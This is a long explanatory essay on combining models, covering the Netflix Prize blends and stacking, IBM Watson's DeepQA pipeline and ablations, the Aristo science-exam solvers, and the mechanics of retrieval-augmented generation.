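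Suppose a customer gives a film 3 stars and two models predict 4 and 2.4, so their errors are +1 and −0.6. Their average squared error is (1 + 0.36)/2 = 0.68. The ensemble predicts their average, 3.2, which is 0.8 away from each prediction, so the spread is 0.8² = 0.64. The ensemble's error is 0.2, and its squared error is 0.04, which equals the average squared error minus the spread, 0.68 − 0.64.

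An ensemble can therefore never do worse than its average member on this measure, though it can easily do worse than its best one. A less accurate model can also be worth adding if it increases the spread enough. From autumn 2008, the BigChaos team used this by stopping each model's training when the blend was at its best, usually after the model's own accuracy had started to decline. Koren, of the allied team BellKor, also overtrained some models because it helped the blend.

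The limit comes from errors that the models share. Suppose M models have errors that average zero, each with variance s², and every pair has correlation r. The variance of their average adds up M variances and M(M − 1) covariances and divides by M²:

[M·s² + M(M − 1)·r·s²] / M² = s²[r + (1 − r)/M]

Averaging ten models with uncorrelated errors removes 90 per cent of the variance. If the errors have a correlation of r = 0.9, the average keeps 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 of a single model's variance, so ten models remove only 9 per cent, and even a million would remove no more than 10 per cent.

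The Netflix models were probably in the second situation. The winning blend's squared error was only about 4.6 per cent below that of the best single model. If the models had all been equally good and the blend a plain average, this would imply a correlation of about 0.95 between their errors. Neither assumption is true, so the figure is only a rough estimate, but a high correlation makes sense because some of the error comes from a customer's mood on the day, which no model could predict.

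Language models share many errors too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 of them. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question, they would have agreed a third of the time. This agreement rate is not r, so it can't be used directly in the formula. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A vote among several leading models is therefore likely to help less than it would if their errors were independent.

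### Stacking

Plain averaging gives every model the same weight, which can waste a useful model. Suppose model A has an error variance of 0.80, model B has 1.00, and the covariance of their errors is 0.70. A plain average has an error variance of (0.80 + 1.00 + 2 × 0.70)/4 = 0.80, the same as A alone. With a weight of 0.75 on A and 0.25 on B, the variance falls to 0.775.

Stacking finds such weights from data. Netflix had marked out 1.4 million of the released ratings as a "probe" set. A team trained its models without those ratings, had each model predict them, and then trained a further model to turn the predictions into the actual ratings. Using ratings that the models had not seen was essential, because a model that had memorised its training data would otherwise look nearly perfect and get far too much weight. Finally, the team retrained the original models on all the data and applied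 the stacking model to their new predictions. (IBM's Watson also used trained models to merge its components' scores.)

The simplest stacking model is linear regression. If X is a table with one row per rating and one column per model, and y holds the actual ratings, the weights that minimise the squared error are:

w = (XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀy

BellKor's 2007 blend used this method. In 2008, BigChaos added a neural network that also took as input the number of ratings each customer and film had, so it could weight the models differently in different cases. Jahrer, Töscher and Legenstein later confirmed in *Combining Predictions for an accurate Recommender System* that a simple linear combination does not give the lowest error. By 2009 the team was training many blends on different groups of models, then combining those blends.

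In the last step, the team used regression to fit its final weights to the quiz set, even though the ratings in that set were secret. The regression needs the sum of x·y for each model, where x is the model's prediction and y is the true rating. That sum equals half of (Σx² + Σy² − Σ(x − y)²). The team knew the first term, could estimate the second from the published variance of the ratings, and calculated the third from the score that Netflix returned for each submission.

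Fitting hundreds of weights this way risks overfitting, where the blend fits the quiz set better than new data. The blog post *bellkor ensemble for recommendations* (2007) had already predicted this problem for BellKor's first blend, and criticised such blends as hard to explain. Töscher and colleagues estimated that fitting 800 sets of predictions would make the quiz score about 0.0007 better than the test score. They reduced the problem by shrinking the weights towards zero. Their final improvement over Cinematch was 10.09 per cent on the quiz set and 10.06 per cent on the test set, so overfitting had very little effect.

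### Did blending speed up progress?

BellKor, a team of three researchers at AT&T, submitted the blend that won the first annual progress prize on 1 October 2007, according to KDnuggets' *Netflix 2007 Progress Prize goes to team KorBell (aka BellKor)* (2007). For the 2008 prize, they teamed up with BigChaos, two researchers at the Austrian firm Commendo. Pragmatic Theory joined them in 2009, and the three teams won the grand prize as BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos.

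| Winning blend | Sets of predictions | Improvement over Cinematch | Blend's RMSE | Best single model's RMSE | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submitted 1 October 2007 | 107 | 8.43% | 0.8712 | 0.8914 | 0.0202 |
| Announced December 2008 | 207 | 9.44% | 0.8616 | 0.8789 | 0.0173 |
| Submitted 26 July 2009 | About 820 | 10.09% | 0.8554 | 0.8756 | 0.0202 |

The first single-model figure is for matrix factorization. Netflix engineers Amatriain and Basilico (2012), in *Netflix Recommendations: Beyond the 5 Stars*, named it as the best algorithm in the 2007 blend. The second is for BellKor's "integrated" model, which put factorization and neighbourhood terms into one equation and trained them together. The third comes from Pragmatic Theory's *8756* (2009), a February blog post about merging BellKor's integrated model with the team's own. Pragmatic Theory called this result the best reported without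 blending and noted that it would rank only 47th on the leaderboard.

The last two are arguably hybrids themselves, since they combine several ideas in one trained model. This barely affects the 2009 comparison, because Koren's best factorization model scored 0.8762.

In the first year the RMSE fell by 0.0802. The best single model accounts for 0.0600 of that, so blending made the first year's gain about a third larger. The winning blend improved by only 0.0096 in the second year and 0.0062 in the third, which ended about two months early when the contest closed. The number of prediction sets almost doubled in the second year and roughly quadrupled in the third.

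Between the 2007 and 2009 prizes, the best blend and the best single model each improved by 0.0158. The exact match is a coincidence, but similar gains are what a level effect would produce. Blending added about 2 percentage points of improvement over Cinematch at both the start and the end. The best evidence for a rate effect comes from the final year, when the blend gained almost twice as much as the best single model. But in the year before, the single model had gained more than the blend.

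The result depends somewhat on what counts as a single model. In 2007, BellKor's chain of an RBM and a neighbourhood method reached 0.8888. If that chain counts as a single model, the first gap falls to 0.0176 and the gap grows by 0.0026 over the two years, which is still a small effect for so much extra work.

Most of the benefit came from the first few models. The blog post *bellkor algorithm overview* (2008) quotes BellKor's finding that blending 3 of its 107 results scored 0.8793, and that blending 11 gave an 8 per cent improvement. In 2009 Koren's tree-based blend scored 0.8606 with 75 selected sets of predictions and 0.8603 with 454. Töscher and colleagues found that 18 results were enough to pass the 10 per cent target, but 11 of those were themselves blends of other models.

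Improving the component models helped more than adding more of them. Koren blended four predictors, including a new factorization model and others from earlier years, and scored 0.8713, almost exactly matching the 107-part blend of 2007. He also thought that accounting for changes over time could matter more than designing more complex algorithms. His neighbourhood model improved from 0.9002 to 0.8870 once it accounted for these changes and for how many films a customer rated in a day.

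By the last month, Koren judged that a new single model was unlikely to improve the blend, and he turned to better blending methods instead. These helped less than he had hoped.

### What the mergers added

The 2008 merger is the easiest to measure. In *The BellKor 2008 Solution to the Netflix Prize* (2008), Bell, Koren and Volinsky reported that their own blend of more than 100 results scored 0.8643. Merging with BigChaos lowered the score to 0.8616. The merger therefore accounted for 0.0027 of that year's 0.0096 improvement, or a little over a quarter.

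On 26 June 2009, after Pragmatic Theory joined, the combined team reached 0.8558 and became the first to pass the target. This started a final 30-day period, in which rivals merged into a team called The Ensemble. The Ensemble reached 0.8553 on the quiz set, against the leaders' 0.8554. Both teams scored 0.8567 on the test set, and The Ensemble lost because it had submitted 20 minutes later.

Chris Volinsky of BellKor, quoted in White's essay on the contest, said that blending worked well only with models that approached the problem differently, and that this was why collaboration had been so effective. This is consistent with the error decomposition, since another team's models are more likely to make different mistakes. However, a merger also brings in more people and ideas, so not all of its gain came from blending.

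### How long the lead lasted

By the end of the contest, no reported single model had matched the blend of October 2007 or any later blend. So the October 2007 blend led single models for at least 21 months. The blends might have kept their leads for longer, but the contest ended, and Netflix cancelled a planned sequel in 2010 after a lawsuit and privacy concerns from the US Federal Trade Commission.

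The blends used far more computation than any single model, and nobody compared the two using equal amounts. But Koren's results suggest that more computation alone would not have made a single model as accurate as the blends. When he increased one factorization model from 200 numbers per film and customer to 2,000, its score improved only from 0.8777 to 0.8762. A different kind of single model might have made better use of the extra computation.

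### Why Netflix did not use the winning blend

Amatriain and Basilico wrote that Netflix did use two algorithms from the contest's 2007 blend, matrix factorization and an RBM. The RBM scored 0.8990 alone, and a linear blend of the two scored about 0.88. Engineers first had to adapt the algorithms to handle more than 5 billion ratings, 50 times as many as in the contest, and new ratings that kept arriving.

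The company also tested some of the later methods but decided that their extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work needed to run them. The two-model blend already improved on Cinematch by about 7.5 per cent, roughly three-quarters of the improvement the grand prize winners achieved with some 820 sets of predictions. Streaming had also become more important than DVDs by post, and it gave Netflix direct evidence of what people watched, so predicting star ratings was a smaller part of making good recommendations.

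## IBM's Watson, 2007 to 2011

IBM's Watson combined techniques that did different jobs, such as reading a question, finding possible answers and weighing the evidence for each one, whereas the Netflix teams blended models that all predicted ratings. Ferrucci (2013), who led the project, describes almost four years of work before Watson beat two human champions at the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* on 14 January 2011.

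In *Jeopardy!*, three contestants race to press a buzzer and answer a clue. A wrong answer loses as much money as a right one earns, so a good player has to judge when not to buzz. *Building Watson* (Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues, 2010) analysed nearly 2,000 past games and found that winners usually answered 40 to 50 per cent of the clues and got 85 to 95 per cent of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62 per cent on average and got 92 per cent right. The team concluded that a machine would need to answer about 70 per cent of clues, get more than 80 per cent of those right, and take about three seconds over each.

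Precision is the share of attempted clues that a system gets right, and accuracy is its precision when it attempts every clue. A system with 40 per cent accuracy can reach 80 per cent precision by attempting only half the clues, if it correctly predicts which ones it will get right. If its predictions are no better than chance, its precision stays at 40 per cent however few clues it attempts.

A big database of facts would not have been enough. In a sample of 20,000 clues, the team found 2,500 types of answer, and the 200 most common covered less than half of the clues. In 2010 Watson could look up the answer directly in a database for fewer than 2 per cent of clues.

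### One clue's path through Watson

IBM called Watson's architecture DeepQA. Ferrucci and colleagues illustrate part of it with the clue "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974". The answer is Richard Nixon, whom President Gerald Ford pardoned.

Watson starts with question analysis. Several programs work out the clue's grammar, and others look for its focus, the part that the answer could replace (here, "He"). Watson also looks for a word that names the type of answer, such as "country". About 12 per cent of clues have no such word, and "He" indicates only that the answer is probably a man.

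In the next stage, primary search, Watson sends several queries to different search engines and databases to collect as much relevant material as possible. The team tuned this stage until the right answer was among the top 250 candidates for about 85 per cent of clues. Later stages could not recover answers that the search had missed, so Watson's accuracy could not exceed about 85 per cent.

Watson then extracts several hundred candidate answers from the titles of documents and the names in passages. A passage about the pardon would supply both Nixon and Ford. Older systems usually chose a type of answer before they searched, so an early mistake could rule out the right answer. Watson instead produces its candidates without considering their type and checks later whether each one fits (Kalyanpur, Murdock and colleagues, 2011, *Leveraging Community-Built Knowledge for Type Coercion in Question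 Answering*).

Several hundred candidates are too many to examine closely. A soft filter runs quick tests, such as estimating how likely a candidate is to be the right type of thing, and passes about 100 on for detailed analysis. The others go straight to the final ranking, so in principle they can still be chosen as the answer.

Watson gathers evidence for each of the 100 candidates with a new search that combines the candidate's name with words from the clue. *Textual evidence gathering and analysis* (2012) describes these searches as running in parallel. The passages Watson finds for Nixon include "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974."

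More than 50 scorers then judge how well the evidence supports each candidate. Three of them compare the clue with this passage in different ways:

- A term-matching scorer counts the words that the clue and the passage share, and gives rarer words more weight.
- A sequence-matching scorer looks for long stretches of similar text, such as the date.
- A logical-form scorer compares who did what to whom.

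Term matching and sequence matching give Nixon and Ford almost identical scores, because both names appear in the same passage beside the same date. The logical-form scorer can separate them, since "He" in the clue received the pardon, and in the passage Nixon received it and Ford granted it.

Other clues depend on other scorers. For "In 1594 he took a job as a tax collector in Andalusia", Watson's two leading candidates were Thoreau and Cervantes. A scorer that checks dates ruled out Thoreau, who was born in 1817.

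Before ranking the candidates, Watson merges different names for the same answer, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe", and combines their scores. But during the televised match, it failed to merge "Steve Wynn" and "Stephen A. Wynn" and listed them as rival answers to one clue (The New Atlantis, 2011).

The final ranking used stacking, as the Netflix teams did. IBM's team trained its stacking models on old clues with known answers, and used separate models for different kinds of question. A faulty component can still distort the ranking despite the learned weights. Slides from IBM Research show a clue that asks for the Frenchman known as the father of bacteriology, for which one score was 16.2 on a chart that runs only up to 1. This distorted the comparison between Louis Pasteur and a film called *How Tasty Was My Little Frenchman*. The engineers fixed this by capping the scores.

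The ranking also gives Watson a confidence in its best answer, which it uses to decide whether to buzz. If a clue is worth V dollars and the answer has probability p of being right, then:

expected gain = pV − (1 − p)V = (2p − 1)V

This is positive when p is above 50 per cent. Watson's actual rule also accounted for the state of the game, but the principle often kept it from giving wrong answers. For a clue about a literary villain whose victims include Severus Snape, its best guess was Harry Potter, with 37 per cent confidence, and the right answer, Voldemort, had only 20 per cent, so Watson did not buzz.

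All this analysis could take two hours for a single clue on one processor core. Epstein, Schor and colleagues explain in *Making Watson fast* that the team designed DeepQA so that many computers could share the work. For example, a scorer might examine one passage at a time, so different machines could handle different passages. With 2,880 cores, Watson answered in two to six seconds.

### PIQUANT, OpenEphyra and the failed pipeline

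A four-person team developed IBM's earlier question-answering system, PIQUANT, over six years. It was among the top three to five systems in the question-answering contest at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where it got about 33 per cent of questions right. Entrants had a week to answer 500 questions, which were much simpler than *Jeopardy!* clues.

The Watson team spent four weeks adapting PIQUANT to *Jeopardy!* and tested it on 500 clues. It was right on 47 per cent of the few clues where it was most confident, and on 13 per cent overall. The text it searched contained the answers to more than 90 per cent of the clues, so most of its errors came from failing to find the answers or to recognise them.

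OpenEphyra, an open-source system developed mainly at Carnegie Mellon University, did no better. Using live web searches, it had correctly answered 45 per cent of one set of TREC questions, but it correctly answered less than 15 per cent of *Jeopardy!* clues. Ferrucci and colleagues accept that more tuning would have improved both systems. The two systems' scores are therefore a low baseline for measuring Watson's progress, and some of Watson's later gains came simply from working on *Jeopardy!* for longer.

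The team also tried two simple approaches separately. A system that used only text search answered more clues correctly overall, but could not distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. A system that used only databases was better at distinguishing them, but produced far fewer answers. Their strengths were complementary, which is a good reason to expect a combination to help.

But the team's first attempt to combine techniques failed. For many months the researchers programmed algorithms from published papers, ranging from detailed logical analysis to methods borrowed from machine translation. They added these to a standard pipeline that analysed the question, decided the type of answer, searched and then picked an answer. Performance barely changed on *Jeopardy!* clues or even on TREC questions, partly because published methods rarely did as well outside their inventors' systems.

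The pipeline was probably another cause. If four stages each work 80 per cent of the time and none can correct an earlier mistake, the whole pipeline succeeds only 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). Better components help, but an error at any stage still ruins the answer. In DeepQA, no single component decides the answer. Each one contributes scores, and the system keeps its alternatives open until the final ranking.

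This failure is a problem for the simplest version of the recombination argument, in which a larger stock of techniques leads to more useful combinations. The team added techniques throughout those months but gained almost nothing from them until it changed how it combined them.

### Progress after 2007

The team adopted DeepQA in the last quarter of 2007. By mid-2008 the system's accuracy on *Jeopardy!* clues was above 50 per cent. By the end of that year, in tests on 12,000 unseen clues, it attempted 70 per cent and got about 70 per cent of those right. In 2010 it got about 85 per cent right at the same attempt rate.

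Ferrucci's (2010) slide presentation *Building Watson*, which has the same title as the article, plots the progress by version. The baseline, presumably PIQUANT, dates from December 2006. DeepQA's version 0.1 followed in December 2007, and versions 0.2 to 0.4 in May, August and December 2008. Versions 0.5 and 0.6 followed in May and October 2009, and versions 0.7 and 0.8 in April and November 2010.

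PIQUANT answered 13 per cent of clues correctly, so its precision on the 70 per cent it was most confident about could have been at most 13/70, or 19 per cent. Precision therefore rose by at least 51 percentage points by the end of DeepQA's first full year, and by about 15 more by 2010.

That looks like a level effect, with a big jump after the new architecture and slower gains later. The slowdown is smaller when measured by the share of wrong answers, which fell from at least 81 per cent to 30 per cent and then halved to 15 per cent over a somewhat longer period. Still, Ferrucci and colleagues described progress after some early jumps as "incremental but steady", and wrote that it had slowed in recent months. The remaining problems were either very difficult or so specialised that each affected only a few clues.

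Some of Watson's precision came from estimating which of its answers were likely to be right. In 2010, it would have got a little under 70 per cent of clues right if it had answered them all. Out of every 100 clues, it answered 70 with 85 per cent precision, getting about 60 right, and would have got fewer than 10 right among the 30 it declined. If it had chosen which clues to answer at random, its precision would have been under 70 per cent.

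None of these figures shows how fast the field would have improved without DeepQA. IBM did not keep a second team working on PIQUANT, and it did not test DeepQA against a strong single-method system. Estimating Watson's lead time therefore requires comparing Watson with later question-answering systems.

By the time of the 2010 article, Watson was winning 64 per cent of practice games against former contestants. In January 2011 it easily beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter in a two-game match that aired that February. This win is weaker evidence than the tests on thousands of clues. Ferrucci and colleagues had already pointed out that a few games cannot measure question answering reliably, since luck and betting matter too. Watson could also buzz in within about eight milliseconds of an electronic signal, while the human players had to react to a light.

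Watson's most famous mistake came on the last clue of the first game, in the category "U.S. Cities". The clue asked for a city whose largest airport is named after a Second World War hero and whose second largest is named after a battle. Both human players answered Chicago, and Watson answered Toronto. According to a reader who commented on the article in The New Atlantis, IBM explained that Watson did not treat the category as a firm guide to the type of answer, because *Jeopardy!* categories are often misleading. Including "this US city" in the clue would reportedly have led Watson to the right answer. If so, the mistake resulted from a flexibility about answer types that helped Watson on most clues.

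### What the scorers contributed

IBM tested how much Watson's evidence scorers contributed by removing them. Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013) report in *Tools and Methods for Building Watson* that the full system, with 50 evidence scorers, answered 71.1 per cent of 3,508 unseen clues correctly. Without the scorers, the system ranked answers using only information from the earlier stages and got 50.0 per cent right, so the 50 scorers together added 21.1 percentage points.

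The table compares this ablation with others. Brown and colleagues report some results as losses from the full system's score of 71.1, so the figures marked "about" are 71.1 minus the reported loss.

| Version of Watson | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full system | 71.1% |
| Any one evidence scorer removed | Above 70.1% |
| All but the best of 16 answer-type scorers removed | About 69% |
| All 16 answer-type scorers removed | About 66% |
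| Simple method of merging and ranking | About 67% |
| All 50 evidence scorers removed | 50.0% |

No single scorer was worth a full point. Brown and colleagues compare Watson to a suspension bridge that does not depend on any one cable. Small losses alone do not prove that the scorers mostly duplicated each other. If 50 scorers shared 21.1 points equally with no overlap, each would be worth 0.42 points, and tests with a few thousand clues can usually detect only differences of at least 0.5 points.

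The 16 scorers that checked whether a candidate was the right type of answer are better evidence of overlap. Together they added nearly 5 points, but the best one added 3 without the others, so the other 15 added only about 2 more.

The team also built a simplified Watson with the full question analysis and search but only one evidence scorer. Many scorers that made no measurable difference to the full system each raised the simplified system's accuracy by 2 to 5 points. If their gains did not overlap, ten such scorers would add 20 to 50 points, but all 50 scorers in the full system added only 21.1. Most of these scorers evidently worked, but other scorers could provide much of the same gain.

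The value of a technique depended on when the team measured it because, Ferrucci and colleagues write, the effect of any one algorithm changed as others joined the system and overlapped with it. In his slides, Ferrucci warned researchers that an algorithm good enough to publish could still disappoint inside Watson, where "your pet idea may be diminished". This is what we would expect if returns were diminishing, and it fits the slowdown of 2010.

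Random samples of clues can also understate the value of a specialised component. A scorer that used geographical facts added 1.9 points on clues where it applied, but far less across the whole quiz. Puzzle clues, such as those that ask for two rhyming words, made up only 2 to 3 per cent of the total, but they usually filled an entire category, and a player who missed all five could lose the game.

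In the table, Watson scored 50.0 per cent even with no evidence scorers, compared with 13 per cent for PIQUANT, although the two systems were tested on different sets of clues. Most of the improvement over PIQUANT therefore came from something other than the 50 scorers. The question analysis, search methods, text collection and trained ranking are all possible sources, and the published experiments do not fully separate their effects.

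The ablations also help to settle an argument about how much of an advance Watson was. The New Atlantis described it as essentially search-engine technology with some basic language processing on top. A reader objected that finding a page that contains the answer is much easier than giving the answer. The results support both views to some extent. Search, question analysis and a trained ranking were enough to answer half of the clues, but a player with 50 per cent accuracy would struggle against champions, and the evidence scorers removed about two-fifths of the remaining errors.

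### The transfer test on TREC questions

In mid-2008 IBM and Carnegie Mellon tested DeepQA on TREC questions to see whether its gains came only from tuning it to *Jeopardy!*. They added components from PIQUANT and OpenEphyra that identified the type of answer and found candidates of that type, then retrained the final ranking on TREC questions. Adding the components took only a few weeks, and the team did not have to reconcile the two systems' answer categories. They repeated the test in 2010.

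| Year | DeepQA without adaptation | DeepQA after adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | About 35% | Above 60% |
| 2010 | 51% | 67% |

PIQUANT and OpenEphyra had both scored below 50 per cent on the TREC questions, even though their builders had designed them for TREC. The 2008 version of DeepQA, with components from both systems added, beat each of them and the unadapted DeepQA by more than 10 points. This is the strongest published evidence that the architecture made other people's components more useful. Some of the gain came from retraining on TREC questions, but the published figures do not show how much.

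The two tests also make a rough factorial experiment, with two years of general improvement as one factor and the TREC adaptation as the other. From a start of 35 per cent, the general improvement alone added 16 points and the adaptation alone added at least 25. Using 60 per cent for the adapted system of 2008:

Interaction = 67 − 51 − 60 + 35 = −9

The gains from the general improvement and the adaptation overlapped. Without any overlap, they would have brought the system to 76 per cent. The overlap is smaller when measured by the share of errors removed. The general improvement left 75 per cent of the errors and the adaptation left 62 per cent, so together they should have left about 30 errors per 100 questions, but the system made 33. The 2010 adaptation also included an extra training step that carried over lessons from *Jeopardy!*. Without that step, the combined score would probably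 have been lower and the overlap larger.

The architecture made components easy to add, but their gains still overlapped. Combining two weak systems in 2008 produced a large benefit, much of which the unadapted DeepQA already provided by 2010.

### Architecture, people or computing power

DeepQA may have sped up progress mainly by making new ideas easy to test. All its components produced results in a common format. Gondek, Lally and colleagues report in *A framework for merging and ranking of answers in DeepQA* that developers could add or revise a scorer without working out by hand how to combine it with the rest, because the system learned the weights. The team ran more than 5,500 experiments in three years, or about five a day.

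In the recombination models of Weitzman and others, the number of combinations that researchers have the resources to test eventually limits growth. DeepQA raised that limit for IBM. The team also became more selective about what to test. Before building anything, researchers estimated how much accuracy would improve if they solved a problem completely. For example, one clue about the novel *Ivanhoe* contained both "his" and "her", and Watson could not tell which pronoun stood for the answer. The team left this problem alone because a check showed that such clues were extremely rare, although it had looked like a common source of errors.

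However, a common format is only one part of this. A team trying to improve a single model could also have used a large cluster, careful testing and estimates of how much each fix would help. Each experiment used about 2,000 hours of processor time on average, so 5,500 experiments would take about 11 million hours, or more than 1,250 years on one processor.

Watson's team was also much larger than PIQUANT's. About 20 researchers worked on Watson for three years, or about 60 person-years, while four people worked on PIQUANT for six years, or 24 person-years. Watson therefore received about two and a half times as much work in total and five times as much per year. The Watson team spent that time on *Jeopardy!*, while PIQUANT was adapted to it for only four weeks.

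Watson's text sources gave it another advantage. *Textual resource acquisition and engineering* (2012) describes set procedures for choosing sources, converting them into a more useful form and expanding them. To expand a source, the team collected related web pages, cut them into short passages and kept the most informative ones. PIQUANT's collection already contained most of the answers, but the extra passages could give Watson more evidence for recognising them.

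Testimony from outside IBM supports the view that new components were not the main cause of Watson's gains. Boris Katz, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose work influenced Watson, took part in a US government programme on question answering that began in 2003. In *The Brains Behind Watson* (Hardesty, 2011), he says that almost everything in Watson already existed by the middle of that programme. In his view, IBM carried out the known techniques far better than anyone else, and Watson's ability to compare thousands of candidate answers mattered most. His account therefore supports two explanations for the gains, the larger team that carried out the techniques and the architecture that compared the answers.

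A much smaller project gives a rough idea of what the design can do without IBM's resources. For a thesis at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte, Gallagher built what he believed was the first open-source counterpart to Watson. Its top answer was correct for 41 per cent of *Jeopardy!* questions, three times PIQUANT's score. This was well below Watson's 71.1 per cent, and also below the 50.0 per cent Watson reached without its evidence scorers. The comparison is loose, because Gallagher used different questions and sources and could learn from IBM's published work. It suggests that the design gives a small team a good start, and that much of Watson's performance came from years of well-funded engineering.

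The closest thing to a controlled comparison is between DeepQA and IBM's earlier, failed pipeline. Months of work on published algorithms achieved little, and results improved dramatically after the team switched to DeepQA. But the team changed almost everything at once, including its measurements, testing routine and engineering practices, and it moved researchers from private offices into one shared room. Nobody tested the standard pipeline with the same people, computers and testing routine, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from DeepQA itself.

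The architecture was probably necessary for such a large team to make progress together, and the TREC test shows that its benefits went beyond one quiz. The evidence that it lastingly sped up progress is much weaker. Integration made experiments easier to organise, but it also made the full system steadily slower to test. By the end, the system had more than 500,000 lines of code in over 130 component projects. The team first combined and tested all new components every week, but as the system grew, the gap between these tests widened to two or three weeks, and eventually the team ran them only when enough had changed.

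### DeepQA outside the quiz

IBM planned from the start to use the technology in business, and by 2010 the team had begun adapting DeepQA to medicine and to searching companies' documents. In an early medical test, the team ran the unchanged *Jeopardy!* system on 188 diagnosis questions from Doctor's Dilemma, an American College of Physicians quiz. A typical question described an inflammation of the nose and asked for its name.

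These questions resembled quiz clues, but IBM's plans for medicine involved a patient's entire record, including symptoms, test results and family history, and a dialogue in which the system would refine its answers as doctors added information. By 2013 IBM was developing commercial applications based on Watson, and Brown and colleagues found that these needed different abilities from *Jeopardy!*, where a contestant gives one answer and never has to justify it. Professionals may want several possible answers, each with evidence convincing enough to act on, so the team had to start measuring how well Watson chose the evidence it showed.

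## Question answering after Watson: many solvers, language models and retrieval

The Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence began work on a question-answering system called Aristo in 2014, three years after Watson's victory. As in Watson, many techniques proposed answers and a trained model weighed them. The team tested Aristo on the science exam that New York State sets for schoolchildren, and kept that test for six years while replacing most of the techniques. This makes Aristo a good case for seeing which parts of a hybrid last.

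### Aristo's solvers

One multiple-choice exam question for 13- and 14-year-olds asks how the particles in a block of iron change when the block melts; the answer is that they move more rapidly. By 2019 Aristo had eight programs, called solvers, that each chose between the options for such questions independently. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (Clark, Etzioni and colleagues, 2019) groups the solvers into three kinds and gives most of their separate scores.

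| Solver | Kind | How it chooses an answer | Grade 8 | Grade 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR | Search and statistics | Looks for a sentence that states the question and the option together | 66.6% | 41.2% |
| PMI | Search and statistics | Measures how often phrases from the question and the option occur together | 69.1% | 47.0% |
| ACME | Search and statistics | Links the question to the option through 5,000 scientific terms | 67.7% | 41.6% |
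| TupleInference | Reasoning | Connects simple facts into a graph that supports an option | 61.4% | 35.4% |
| Multee | Reasoning | Judges whether retrieved sentences imply an option | 68.9% | 56.0% |
| Qualitative reasoning | Reasoning | Works out how a change in one quantity affects another | – | – |
| AristoBERT | Language model | Reads the question, an option and retrieved sentences | 86.6% | 75.5% |
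| AristoRoBERTa | Language model | Does the same with a model that learned from much more text | 88.2% | 82.3% |
| Full Aristo | All of these | Weighs the solvers' answers | 91.6% | 83.5% |

The qualitative solver has no scores in the table because it answers only a small share of the questions.

Aristo merged the solvers' answers by two-step stacking. It first converted each solver's raw score for an option into a probability that the option was right, then combined the probabilities using learned weights. The team found this more reliable than a single step, given how few training questions it had.

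### One component and the jump of 2019

Aristo's score on the grade 8 exam rose unevenly:

| Year | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 36.4% | 58.1% | 63.1% | 72.2% | 73.1% | 91.6% |

Combining techniques brought much of the early progress. According to *Combining Retrieval, Statistics, and Inference to Answer Elementary Science Questions*, earlier work with Markov logic networks, which attach probabilities to logical rules, had not beaten a plain text search. Combining search, word statistics and simple inference gave substantially better results. But by 2018 the gains had almost stopped.

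Then the team added pretrained language models. AristoRoBERTa alone scored 15.1 points more than the whole 2018 system, so one new component could account for about four-fifths of the 18.5-point gain over 2018. Combining it with the other solvers added 3.4 points, or only four questions on a 119-question test.

Larger tests give a better estimate of how much the combination helped. On 632 grade 12 questions it added 1.3 points, whereas replacing BERT with RoBERTa, a newer model of the same type, had added 6.8. The team also used ARC, a collection of science questions in two sets. The Challenge set holds the questions that both the IR and PMI solvers get wrong, so those solvers can't help there, and the Easy set therefore overstates how much they help. The full system gained 4.1 points over AristoRoBERTa on the Easy set and lost 0.3 on the Challenge set. Pooling all 3,548 questions removes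 this bias and gives a gain of 2.7 points, from 76.8 to 79.5 per cent.

AristoRoBERTa was still partly a combined system, because it merged two versions of the model and read sentences that a search engine had found. Search had previously been one of several solvers that voted on an answer, but now it supplied the language model with information. Search was also the weak point. Clark and colleagues examined 30 of Aristo's mistakes and found that in 57 per cent of them no retrieved sentence supported the right answer. Aristo had good evidence and still chose wrongly in only 13 per cent. One of these mistakes was on a question about the best unit for distances to other solar systems. Aristo had found a sentence recommending light years but chose astronomical units.

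The 2018 hybrid led for about a year before a language model with a search engine overtook it. The updated 2019 hybrid still scored slightly higher than its best component. All these scores exclude questions with diagrams or written answers, which leaves only about a quarter of the grade 8 exam.

### How retrieval works, step by step

Later systems kept the pairing of search and language model and dropped most of the rest. The best-known early design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. It works in five steps:

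1. Split the documents. The team cut Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words.
2. Index them. A neural network turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. Encode the question. A second network turns the question into a vector of the same length.
4. Find passages. The system multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors, adds up the products and picks the passages with the highest totals.
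5. Generate an answer. A language model reads the question alongside each retrieved passage and calculates how probable each answer is.

The simplest version then adds up the evidence over the k retrieved passages:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

Here x is the question, y is an answer and z is a passage. The weight p(z | x) measures how relevant the passage is to the question, and is proportional to exp(d(z) · q(x)), where d(z) is the passage's vector and q(x) is the question's.

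Suppose the system retrieves three passages with weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. After reading the first, the language model gives answer A a probability of 0.9 and answer B 0.05. After the second, it gives A 0.1 and B 0.8, and after the third, A 0.1 and B 0.7. Multiplying each probability by its passage's weight and adding the results gives A 0.36 + 0.035 + 0.025 = 0.42 and B 0.02 + 0.28 + 0.175 = 0.475. The system answers B, even though the most relevant passage supports A.

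In a second version, the system does this sum for each token (roughly, a word) instead of once for the whole answer, so it can draw on different passages as it writes. When the team asked for a quiz clue about Hemingway, the system took *The Sun Also Rises* from one passage and *A Farewell to Arms* from another.

This training raises the probability of the correct answer, so the question encoder learns to rank passages higher when they help the language model, without anyone having to label which passages are useful. The passage encoder stays fixed because changing it would require encoding all 21 million passages again.

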